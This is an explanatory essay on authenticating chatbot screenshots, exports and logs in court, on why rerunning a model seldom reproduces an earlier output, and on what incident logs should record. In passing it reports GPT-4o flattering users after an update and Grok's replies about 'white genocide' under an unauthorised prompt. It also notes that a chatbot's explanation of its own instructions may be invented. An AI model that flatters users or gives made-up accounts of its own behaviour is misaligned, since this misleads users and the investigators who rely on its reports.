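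The cost is modest for a commercial dispute. In 2013 the Internet Archive charged $250 per request plus $20 for each address, or $30 if the address led to a downloadable file, so two ordinary pages cost $290. But the Archive discourages requests, and Peplinski advises lawyers to try everything else first. They can ask the other side to agree that the copy is accurate, send it a formal request to admit this, or question whoever maintains the website. An opponent who knows what its page said will often find it hard to deny that the copy is accurate.

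Most other archives do not provide an affidavit that a proponent can use. Hashem and Grinberg noted in 2022 that Perma.cc, a service that captures pages on request, and archive.today offered no documents for verifying their copies in court. They considered this a drawback of strict authentication because those services sometimes had better copies than the Wayback Machine. The requirement looks more sensible now that archive.today's operator has been found to have altered stored pages. Even if a copy of unknown quality is the only one available, a court still needs someone to answer questions about who could have changed it.

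### Why courts disagree about judicial notice

The Kansas court in *Marten* also took judicial notice that PlattForm's sites had displayed the information. Six years later the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused to allow judicial notice in a case where $142,000 depended on an old web page.

According to Judge Higginbotham's opinion in *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), Davie Shoring bid $177,500 by telephone for a large housing module at a bankruptcy auction, then refused to pay when the module proved difficult to remove from storage. The company said the auction's online terms limited a defaulting bidder's liability to 20% of the bid, or $35,500. Henderson, the auctioneer, no longer had the auction on its website, so Davie Shoring offered the terms in evidence as a printout and as a copy from the Wayback Machine. The trial judge admitted the printout,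 took judicial notice of the archived copy and limited the damages to $35,500.

The Fifth Circuit reversed on both the printout and the archived copy. Henderson's office manager had introduced the printout, but the terms came from Proxibid, a separate company that handled the bidding. She had searched Proxibid's site with a colleague's help and could testify only that the printout was what she had found there. She did not know how Proxibid kept its records, so she could neither authenticate the printout nor qualify it as a business record. No one had testified about the archived copy. The appeals court held that a private internet archive is not a source whose accuracy is beyond reasonable question, and it sent the case back.

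Some of the disagreement between courts comes from a misread precedent. In 2010 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, issued a brief order in *Juniper Networks v. Shipley* refusing to take notice of an archived page because nobody had offered it to the trial court. Many trial courts later cited the order as support for taking notice, though, as Higginbotham pointed out, it had never held that notice was proper. The Kansas court in *Marten* also cited it, but relied more heavily on *O'Toole v. Northrop Grumman*, a binding appeals court decision that said a trial judge should have taken notice of figures on the defendant's website. Those figures, however, were on the live site rather than in an archive.

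The courts also differed in whether they focused on the particular dispute or the kind of source. The Kansas court noted that the pages had been PlattForm's own and that PlattForm could not say what was wrong with the copies. The Fifth Circuit concluded that an archive's reliability could not be self-evident if other appeals courts required a witness to establish it. In *Weinhoffer*, the page had belonged to Proxibid, which was not a party, so the bankruptcy trustee suing Davie Shoring was in a poor position to say what it had contained. Another judge, in Texas, had refused to take judicial notice because the Wayback Machine's terms of use disclaim any guarantee of accuracy.

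Peplinski lists fifteen decisions from 2013 to 2021 in support of judicial notice and argues that a crawler cannot alter what it captures, but overlooks what happens when the archive later assembles the page. When the parties really disagree about an old page, the Fifth Circuit's position seems better, because notice would stop a civil jury from considering the errors that archives are known to make, and an affidavit costs little compared with most federal lawsuits. The case for requiring an affidavit is weaker when the page belonged to the opponent and the opponent can't identify a mistake. The Federal Circuit has also accepted notice for a narrower purpose, allowing the Wayback Machine in *Valve v. Ironburg* (2021) to establish that an exhibit, which Valve had authenticated by other means, was publicly accessible on the date of capture.

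Less formal tribunals outside the United States can avoid much of this. The ombudsman who compared page histories in Mr M's complaint against Santander decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, without applying a court's rules on admitting evidence. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, may accept information that a court would exclude. The record may still contain errors, so the tribunal has to decide how much weight to give it.

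### A chatbot answer as a screenshot, an export and a log

Jake Moffatt's screenshot raised no dispute because Air Canada conceded that its chatbot had given a misleading answer. If the airline had instead denied giving the answer, in a court applying the US federal rules, the screenshot would clearly have been relevant, because Moffatt's claim depended on having received that answer. The evidence he would have needed to authenticate it would have depended on which record of the conversation survived.

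With a screenshot, Moffatt could testify to having had the conversation, taken the picture and seen the words it shows. That should normally be enough to authenticate it under Rule 901. Moffatt is in a better position than Henderson's office manager, who had not seen the auction terms at the relevant time. A screenshot can also be easier to authenticate than an archived copy of a page, because the person who saw the display is usually a party to the case and available to testify. But Moffatt would not know which model version wrote the answer, what the system prompt said or whether other customers received the same advice. If the screenshot is cropped, Air Canada can ask the court to admit the rest of the conversation, provided someone still has it.

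Air Canada could reply that anyone can fake a screenshot, but to raise a real doubt it would need something specific, such as a log from the same minute with different words. A browser's built-in tools do let a user change the words on a displayed page in seconds, without any AI. But in *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the Fourth Circuit upheld a trial judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message. The defendant had made no effort to connect the demonstration to the messages in the case.

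An export is a file of past conversations that some services let users download from their accounts. It usually includes more of the conversation than a screenshot, often with timestamps. Moffatt could testify to requesting the file and recognising the conversation, but would not know how the company's software had stored the messages, whether it had left any out, or which time zone it had used. An employee could certify those details under Rule 902(13). If the dispute was over whether Moffatt had edited the file after downloading it, Rule 902(14) would help only if somebody had recorded the file's digest before the alleged edit. The simplest check would be for the company to produce its own copy of the conversation. If it still had a copy and chose not to produce it, its objection to the export would be less persuasive.

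The operator's log can be used to answer more questions than the other two records, but the user cannot authenticate it alone. Someone who knows how the system writes and keeps its entries must testify or sign a certificate. If the log is offered as a business record, Rule 803(6) also requires that the company made it at or near the time of the conversation, as a regular practice of its business, and the opponent can try to show that it is untrustworthy. A company that routinely logs every conversation can meet these conditions more easily than one whose staff assembled a transcript after a complaint. A log built to reveal later changes would strengthen the testimony, though the federal rules do not require one.

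In *Weinhoffer*, Henderson sent its bidders to Proxibid's site and then could not prove what the site had shown. A business that buys its chatbot from a supplier may be in the same position. An airline's customer-service manager, for example, can produce a transcript from the supplier's dashboard but may be unable to explain how the supplier keeps its records. The airline would need a witness or certificate from the supplier. If the supplier relies on an AI company's model, the supplier and the AI company may hold different parts of the record.

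All of this applies only if the operator kept the log and the user can get it. In a lawsuit, a party can demand relevant records from its opponent, and a court can order a company to stop deleting them, as one did with ChatGPT's outputs in 2025. If there is no transcript, as in Mr W's complaint about Santander's chatbot, the user's account is still evidence. A US court could also have heard Mr W describe what the chatbot told him, and Santander could have cross-examined him to test his memory.

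### Proving that a chatbot said it, and proving that it is true

Moffatt's claim depended on the chatbot's answer being wrong, and Ashley MacIsaac's claim against Google depends on the AI Overview being false. Neither claimant would be offering the output to prove that its content is true, so there would be no hearsay objection even if a court treated AI outputs as ordinary statements. The same applies to an output offered to explain why someone acted as they did, or to show that a company knew its product was giving dangerous answers.

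The legal question changes when a party wants the court to believe the output. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. An accurate log would prove that ChatGPT produced this conclusion, but would not make it more reliable. Bellin argues in his abstract, which Solum (2026) reproduces in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, that no US rule squarely prevents such testimony when the witness is not an expert. The hearsay rule covers only statements by people. Furman makes the related point that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

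Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements, so that courts would exclude them unless an exception applied. This has the advantage of using a framework judges already know. But many hearsay exceptions rest on ideas about human motives, such as the idea that people rarely say things against their own interests unless they are true, and it isn't obvious what would replace those ideas for a language model. Bellin's proposal should not obstruct someone who is only trying to prove what a chatbot displayed, since a statement is hearsay only if it is offered to prove that what it asserts is true.

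One log can contain both kinds of material. If Moffatt had told the chatbot about a grandmother's death, that message would be a human statement. It would be hearsay if Moffatt offered it to prove the death, but not if Moffatt offered it to show what question the chatbot was answering. If a user asks a chatbot why it gave a harmful answer, and it replies that its instructions required it to, the log proves that the chatbot gave this explanation. An investigator who wants to prove what the instructions were needs the system prompt itself, because the explanation may be invented.

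### Would proposed Rule 707 cover chat logs?

An expert witness who relies on an AI tool must satisfy federal Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts or data and reliable methods, reliably applied. A party could avoid that test by offering the tool's output without an expert, perhaps through a technician who ran the tool but doesn't know how it works. Federal rule-makers have proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's requirements to output offered this way.

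The version published for comment in August 2025 referred to "machine-generated evidence". The Washington Legal Foundation, WLF (2026), objected that this term would literally include a computer printout. The committee's revised draft covers only products of artificial intelligence. According to Furman, the revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced the output, but would allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. It would also require the proponent to give notice.

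Neither version would apply to most chat logs offered to prove what a chatbot said. The rule covers only output that would be expert testimony if a human witness gave it. A passenger who says "the chatbot told me I had 90 days" is reporting an event, which needs no expertise. The software that saves the conversation would not normally meet the revised draft's definition of artificial intelligence either, because it makes no predictions, recommendations or decisions. The rule could apply if a party offered a chatbot's opinion on a crash to prove what caused it. It could also apply to part of a log, such as a label reading "user at high risk of self-harm" that the operator's software added using a second model. A party offering the label to prove that the user was at risk would be relying on something close to a clinical assessment. If the party only wanted to prove that the operator had received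 a warning, the label's accuracy would not matter in the same way.

Under the draft rule's explanatory note, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A company that wanted a court to trust its model's conclusions would therefore have a reason to keep good logs, even though the rule would not govern using those logs to prove what the model said.

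Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The Advisory Committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to send it forward, and the Standing Committee above it agreed in June, returning the draft for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that no version could take effect for more than three years. The Advisory Committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In Canada, Ontario's draft rules cover AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November 2026, according to Wilbur (2026), *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

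A separate US draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), bears more directly on disputed screenshots. A party claiming that generative AI had fabricated an item would have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering it would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic, which is harder than the usual test. A witness's word would ordinarily no longer be enough. Furman says the committee is holding the draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem, and only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with it. The draft covers text as well as video, so it could apply to a chat screenshot made with an image generator, but not to one faked by retyping the words in a browser, which the judge would have to assess under the usual test.

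## Why asking a model again does not recover its earlier output

When two sides dispute a screenshot and nobody kept a log, asking the chatbot the same question again gives only weak evidence of what it said earlier, because a model can answer the same question differently a minute later. Suppose Air Canada had denied that its chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong advice about bereavement fares. Its lawyers could have typed in Moffatt's question, received the correct policy and shown the tribunal the result, but the chatbot could still have given him the wrong advice earlier. Regeneration, sending the same input again to obtain an earlier output, can fail for several unrelated reasons.

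### Random sampling and the seed

The simplest reason is that software normally picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the chance of getting the whole answer again. For a 100-token answer in which each token had a probability of 0.95, that chance is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Most of the other possible answers would probably mean the same thing in slightly different words, but a dispute can depend on a single word, such as "before" or "after".

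The random choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, a calculation that always turns the same starting number, called the seed, into the same series of random-looking numbers. The software can use this series by dividing the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. If "days" has the stretch from 0 to 0.95 and the next number is 0.40, the software picks "days". It will make the same picks in every run as long as both the seed and the probabilities stay the same. In an example from the AI company Cohere's documentation, two requests to "say a random word" with the seed 45 both return "onomatopoeia". Cohere also warns that updates to the model may invalidate the seed.

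A seed can help to recover an output only if somebody recorded the seed at the time, because a different seed starts a different series of random numbers. People who use a chatbot through an app normally don't see the seed. Developers who send requests from their own programs can sometimes set it, but OpenAI's *Advanced usage* promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs when the seed and every other setting stay the same. OpenAI also returns a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when the company changes its server configuration, which it says may happen a few times a year. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint both match, and that longer outputs generally vary more.

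Some companies have been withdrawing these controls. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that OpenAI had marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and left it out of another. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change in a later model.

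Even at a temperature of zero, the same input often doesn't give the same output every time. In theory it should, because at that setting the software always picks the most probable token. But Anthropic used to warn developers that even at zero the results "will not be fully deterministic".

### How a busy server changes the arithmetic

To work out the probabilities, a model adds up huge quantities of numbers, and it does so in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

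- (1000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1004, which rounds to 1000. Adding the second 4 gives 1004 again, which rounds to 1000.
- 1000 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8. Adding it to 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

Real formats behave the same way. BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models, has only two or three decimal digits of precision. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers in different orders, even in a much more precise format.

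Such small errors change the text when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the most probable tokens at the point where two runs of the same question diverged. In one run "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature zero the software picks the most probable token, however narrow its lead, so one answer continued with "know" and the other with "have". From there the model was continuing two different texts, so the answers could drift much further apart.

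A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once, but the calculations that a language model normally uses to produce text do not depend on which core finishes first. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times gives exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues that the timing of parallel work mostly does not explain why a computer would add the same numbers in a different order, although this is a common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give.

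Its own explanation is that the output depends on how many other people are using the service. To save time, a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch and processes them at once. The kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, divide the work according to the size of the batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole sum for one request. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split one request's sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and combine the results. In the example above, one core working from left to right would get 1000, but two cores that took 1000 and 4 + 4 separately would get 1010. The user has no way of knowing how busy the server was.

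Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same.

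Both birthplaces are correct, so the first divergence was harmless. But the experiment also shows why failing to reproduce an answer is weak evidence that the model never gave it. If each run had an independent 0.8% chance of producing "New York City", someone who asked 50 times would have a 67% chance of never seeing it. A company that tries a customer's question a few dozen times without getting the alleged answer has not shown that the customer made it up.

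Server load can also change an answer's substance. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model the 1,319 school mathematics problems in a standard test and changed only the load on SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. The answers to 33 of the problems (2.5%) changed.

Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware as well as the batch size. They ran four models at temperature zero in twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Results varied most for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, its accuracy across the twelve configurations had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy figure is so large partly because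 AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On a larger mathematics test, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point, but more than 90% of its answers still differed somewhere between configurations, which matters more to anyone trying to recover a particular text.

With FP32, a 32-bit format, only 2.2% of the answers differed. But FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs, making it too expensive for many services.

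### The price and limits of deterministic inference

Batch-invariant kernels are slower than ordinary ones because they can't adapt to the workload. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with standard settings. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the standard time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang's deterministic mode. That mode also accepts a seed for each request, so it can repeat outputs at temperatures above zero, but LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

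Deterministic inference can also slow down other customers' requests. *LLM-42 (2026)* describes a case in which one request that needed determinism forced the whole batch through the slower kernels and cut the server's throughput by 56%. It suggests this may be why deterministic inference was still largely confined to debugging and verification in January 2026.

The slowdown from deterministic output is shrinking quickly, however. Detent keeps many of the fast kernels but prevents batch size from affecting which kernel the server uses. In tests by Xin and colleagues, with settings tuned to the load, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes already built into SGLang and a similar program, vLLM. If these results hold up in large commercial services, speed will soon be a weak reason not to offer a deterministic mode.

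A "deterministic" mode may not cover everything that varies on a real server. A server can process a long prompt in one piece or several, and it can reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began the same way. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang for these variations. With a version of Llama, most tests gave exactly matching numbers. With Google's Gemma3-4B, every deterministic configuration had mismatches in every type of test, and dividing the prompt differently in vLLM changed the numbers in all 90 comparisons. Mismatched numbers don't always change the words, since the top-scoring token may be well ahead of the others, but identical words are no longer guaranteed. The paper's own system, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons and comes with a machine-checked proof, though it is slower than either program's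 standard mode.

Different hardware can also change a model's output. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different types of GPU. They built kernels that performed a model's main matrix calculations identically on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Large services may use a wider mix of chips. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so a repeated request could reach a different kind of chip from the original.

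Image generators have the same problem with batches, even with a fixed seed. *Reproducible by Seed? (2026)* found no published test of an equivalent fix for them.

### Context that the user never saw

Someone who repeats a question may unknowingly send the model a different input, and then even perfect arithmetic would not help recover the earlier output. Besides the question, the system prompt and any retrieved documents, the model may receive facts the product has saved about the user from earlier chats (usually called memory) and results from tools such as a calendar.

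Cooper and colleagues discovered by accident that a change of date in the prompt can alter a model's output. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the date into the system prompt. When a series of their tests ran past midnight, the model received otherwise identical questions with different dates. Up to 37.6% of the prompts then gave different outputs on different GPUs when they would otherwise have matched, which could be mistaken for a hardware problem. If a date unrelated to the questions can have this effect, a paragraph of saved personal details probably can too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that memory had in some cases made ChatGPT's flattery worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

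Retrieved documents and tool results change for reasons outside the model. If an assistant looked up a shop's returns policy on Monday and the shop rewrote the page on Tuesday, asking the same question on Wednesday gives the model different text. A web archive might have the old page, but the investigator would need to know which page the assistant read and which part of it reached the model. Retrieved material can also change quickly. When the Eve Appeal repeated health searches, the AI Overviews drew on different sources.

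Asking again in the same conversation gives the model a different input, because the context now contains the first answer and whatever the user said about it. Starting a new conversation removes the first answer, but also all the messages that led up to it.

Developers can see more than ordinary users, but they may not have the whole context either. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced "message threads", which keep a conversation on the company's server so that each new request needs to include only the new messages. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a thread is deleted within an hour of its last use. A developer who logged only the final request would then have the last question without the conversation before it. The model's intermediate text can also be missing. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, text that the model writes between its uses of tools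 comes back to the developer's program empty by default. That text is part of the context the model used to write its final answer.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A company can change a model's weights, system prompt or servers without changing its name. OpenAI changed both the weights and the system prompt of GPT-4o in less than a week, after an update made the model flatter users. It began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A user who received a worrying answer on Saturday and asked the same question on Wednesday would have been using a different version of the model, also called GPT-4o.

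OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it the previous May. The company did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little about such changes. It also tests candidate versions on a small number of users before a full release. Two people using "GPT-4o" at the same moment may therefore have different versions, so the date alone can't always establish which one a person used. Companies also withdraw old versions, so an outsider can't count on being able to go back and check them.

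The change to Grok in May 2025 affected only its instructions. xAI said that someone had modified the prompt of its reply bot on X without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial…* (2025). Grok answered some questions about baseball, video games and the streaming service HBO Max with remarks about "white genocide". Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply on the same subject. Because the answers kept making nearly identical points, Golbeck concluded that somebody had written an instruction to produce them.

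Repeating a question was a good way to investigate Grok while the instruction was in place. By Thursday the bot had apparently stopped, and its earlier replies had been deleted, so repeating the question would have shown no sign of a problem. The replies had been public posts, and reporters had already seen them. If they had been in a private chat, only the user and xAI might have had copies. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a software-sharing site that keeps a history of changes. That should make it easier to find out which instructions applied on a given day, provided the published prompt is the one in use.

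In August and September 2025, Anthropic had three faults in the systems that run Claude. These are harder cases because neither a new model nor a new system prompt caused them. The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed nothing. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

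The third fault was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic found that the fault depended on what the chip had done before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt "might work perfectly on one request and fail on the next". The company confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but undid the change there anyway as a precaution. Its engineers also struggled to get the original evidence, because privacy controls limited their access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not reported. An outsider trying to reproduce a bad answer would have been in a much worse position than these engineers, who ran the servers.

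Another case at Anthropic, in spring 2026, combined hidden context with a change of service. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming assistant to three changes in the product around the model:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the assistant used less reasoning by default.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly removed the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour.
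- From 16 to 20 April, an added line in the system prompt told the model to keep its answers short, which slightly lowered its performance in one of the company's tests.

Developers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected. A person who tested the model that way to check a complaint would have found it working normally. The second change was especially hard to reproduce because it depended on the user having taken a break, so two people with identical conversations on the screen could get different results. Neither Anthropic's internal use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first.

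### Would deterministic inference make logs unnecessary?

Cooper and colleagues give finance, healthcare and law as fields that need to replay a model's exact response for audits. An operator could regenerate that response on request, instead of storing every conversation, only if the service always gave the same output for the same input.

Xin and colleagues' description of an output makes it fairly easy to see what that would take. They write it as

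*y* = *F*(*x*, *s*; *M*, *D*, *T*; *B*)

where *y* is the output and

- *x* is the prompt, meaning everything the model receives
- *s* is the seed
- *M* is the model's weights and code
- *D* is the deployment, including the software build, the type of GPU and how the server divides the model among GPUs
- *T* is the group of settings that Detent fixes in advance
- *B* is the state of the batch, including the other requests in it and any stored calculations

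Deterministic inference makes *y* the same for every value of *B*. This helps because *B* is the one item that would be almost impossible to record and recreate. All the other items still have to match exactly, and the operator can know what they were only by keeping a log of them.

Leaving the output out of the log would save the operator little storage. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters of English, so an answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4,000 characters, or a few kilobytes. To regenerate the answer instead, the operator would have to keep the old weights, the old software and suitable chips in working order for as long as anyone might ask for it. Leaving the output out would also do little for privacy, since the operator would still have to keep the user's messages and any personal details that the product had added to them.

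A replay can also be misleading. If the original server had a fault like the one in Anthropic's token-finding shortcut, a replay on a repaired server would produce the output the user should have received instead of the faulty one. An investigator can notice the difference by comparing the replay with the original output, but if the log doesn't contain that output, the replay would look like a faithful copy.

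Deterministic inference is more useful as an addition to a log. An investigator who suspects that one line of the system prompt affected the output can replay the exchange, then remove the line and replay it again. If the first replay matches the log and the second doesn't, the line did affect it. On an ordinary server, the output might have changed anyway, so the investigator would have to run each version many times to separate the line's effect from random variation. Deterministic inference can also help check whether a logged output came from the model named in the log.

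### What personalised web pages have in common with outputs

Many web pages have a milder form of these problems. When a customer opens an account page, the server builds it from a template, the customer's data and perhaps the customer's location. It may also assign visitors at random to different designs to see which sells more. Reloading the page later can therefore produce something different, and the page's address doesn't show which template or data the server used the first time. PayPal faced partly this problem in *White v. PayPal*, because people had signed up through different screens.

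But the software that fills in a web page template usually produces the same words from the same data, however many other visitors the site has. A company that keeps its old templates and dated copies of its database can often work out what a customer saw, even if nobody saved the page. A company that keeps a model's inputs just as carefully may still be left with 80 possible answers.

Different users also tend to see the same words on a personalised page. Two customers who signed up through the same PayPal screen on the same day would normally have seen the same terms, apart from their own details, so one customer's screenshot could help to prove what the other saw. The same reasoning would be risky for the AI Overview that Ashley MacIsaac complains of, because someone else may have made the same search on the same day and received a summary without the false statement.

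## What a log must contain to reconstruct an incident

Running the model again won't reliably reproduce an earlier output, so an investigator depends on what the operator recorded at the time. A transcript may be enough for a claim like Jake Moffatt's, but it seldom shows why the model answered as it did.

### Which records reveal which causes

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and work back to the records that could reveal them. They take the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes that may run from the airline's management to a pilot's mistake. Their framework is for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a payment service, but much of it also suits an ordinary chatbot. It has three groups of causes:

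- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that assembles the model's input and passes on its output.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion. They include the task, the tools and the information that the model received.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something in the input, to understand it, to choose a sensible course of action or to carry it out. The terms are labels for faults that an observer can see, and they don't assume that a model thinks as a person does.

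These causes often combine. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. When the order system has received too many requests, it rejects the lookup and the agent gives generic advice. The rejection is a contextual factor, but an investigator could also blame the scaffolding for not handling it or the model for not mentioning it, and each explanation leads to a different repair.

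The records fall into three categories. An activity log holds the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters, any second model that checks the first, and the code that returns text to the user. System documentation covers how the developer trained and configured the system, with a change log for each new model version. In serious cases investigators may also need access to the system itself, running the same version in the same environment. Tool information covers each tool's capabilities, the errors it returned, and its state (such as the contents of a shopping basket) before, during and after the agent used it.

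Ezell and colleagues match each record to the causes it can help identify. Change logs and scaffolding logs help identify system factors. The user's prompt, outside material and most information about tools help identify contextual factors. The model's outputs, its written reasoning and details such as timestamps can help identify both of these and cognitive errors. The matching seems too strict in treating the user's prompt as no help in finding cognitive errors, because an investigator needs the question to tell whether the model misread it.

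An incident report would give the exact version, the settings that are not sensitive and a redacted log. The developer would keep the complete records for investigators who asked for them. If a tool's instructions were on a public web page, the report could link to an archived copy from the date of the incident.

Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve the organisation's records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards the company had documented. A log of Grok's system prompt could have shown that it contained the instruction about South Africa, but not that nobody had authorised the instruction.

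### A refund answer, field by field

Suppose an online shop refunds full-price goods within 30 days but only exchanges goods bought in a sale. A customer asks its chatbot about a coat, reads that a refund is available and sends the coat back. The shop refuses to refund it because it was a sale item. A full record of the exchange might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 4 November 2026, 16:42:07 UTC |
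| Exact text sent to the model | 1,900 tokens: the system prompt, the returns page and the customer's message, "I bought a coat on 15 October. Can I get a refund?" |
| Model version | The supplier's identifier for one fixed set of weights |
| System prompt | Version 41, in use since 2 November; tells the model to answer only from the shop's own pages |
| Retrieved documents | The shop's returns page, copied at 06:00 that day, with both rules on it |
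| Settings | Temperature 0.7; seed 8812; answers limited to 200 tokens |
| Raw output | "Yes, you can get a refund within 30 days. If you bought it in the sale, we can only exchange it." |
| Filter decisions | A filter against advertising matched "in the sale" and deleted the second sentence |
| Text displayed | "Yes, you can get a refund within 30 days." |

The model received the right rules and stated them correctly, but a filter meant to stop the chatbot from advertising then deleted the part that mattered to this customer. The shop can easily see this with all nine fields, but it could blame the wrong cause if even one is missing.

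Without the displayed text, the shop's records would seem to prove that the chatbot had warned the customer about sale goods. If the customer then produced a screenshot without the warning, the shop might in good faith accuse them of cropping or faking the image.

If the raw output were missing instead, the shop would probably blame the model, because it would see a correct returns page going in and an incomplete answer coming out. It might rewrite the system prompt or switch to another model, but the filter would keep deleting the same sentence.

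If the log held both texts but no filter decisions, the shop would know that some step had removed the sentence after the model wrote it, but not which step, because an answer may pass through several filters and a translation step before it reaches the customer.

The exact text sent to the model already includes the words of the system prompt and the retrieved documents, but separate fields for them record where those words came from and when. If the answer had been wrong from the start, the date of the copied page would show whether the chatbot was using an old version of the rules. The system prompt's version number lets the shop find who last changed the instructions and which other conversations those instructions affected.

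A log with these parts but without the exact text would not show how the software had joined them. The software might have shortened the returns page to fit and lost the paragraph about sale goods, or left out the customer's earlier messages. Software can also add text that nobody typed, as when a template inserted the date that disturbed Cooper and colleagues' tests.

The other three fields matter less for this complaint. If the settings and the raw output were both missing, nobody could rule out that the model had reached its length limit after one sentence. Without the model version, the shop could settle the complaint but could not rerun the same model or check whether a change of model had affected other customers. Without the time, the shop would struggle to match the entry to a screenshot and could not tell whether the conversation came before or after a change to the returns page.

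The shop can store each version of the system prompt once and log only the version number with each conversation, much as a web archive's "revisit" record points to an earlier copy. It then has to keep every old version for as long as any log entry refers to it.

### What the model produced and what the user saw

A "chat transcript" can mean either the raw output or the displayed text, and a company may not know which one its software saves. The two can differ. Many chatbots display words as the model writes them, so a user may read a sentence that a safety check removes two seconds later. The log must then record both the text that appeared and when it disappeared.

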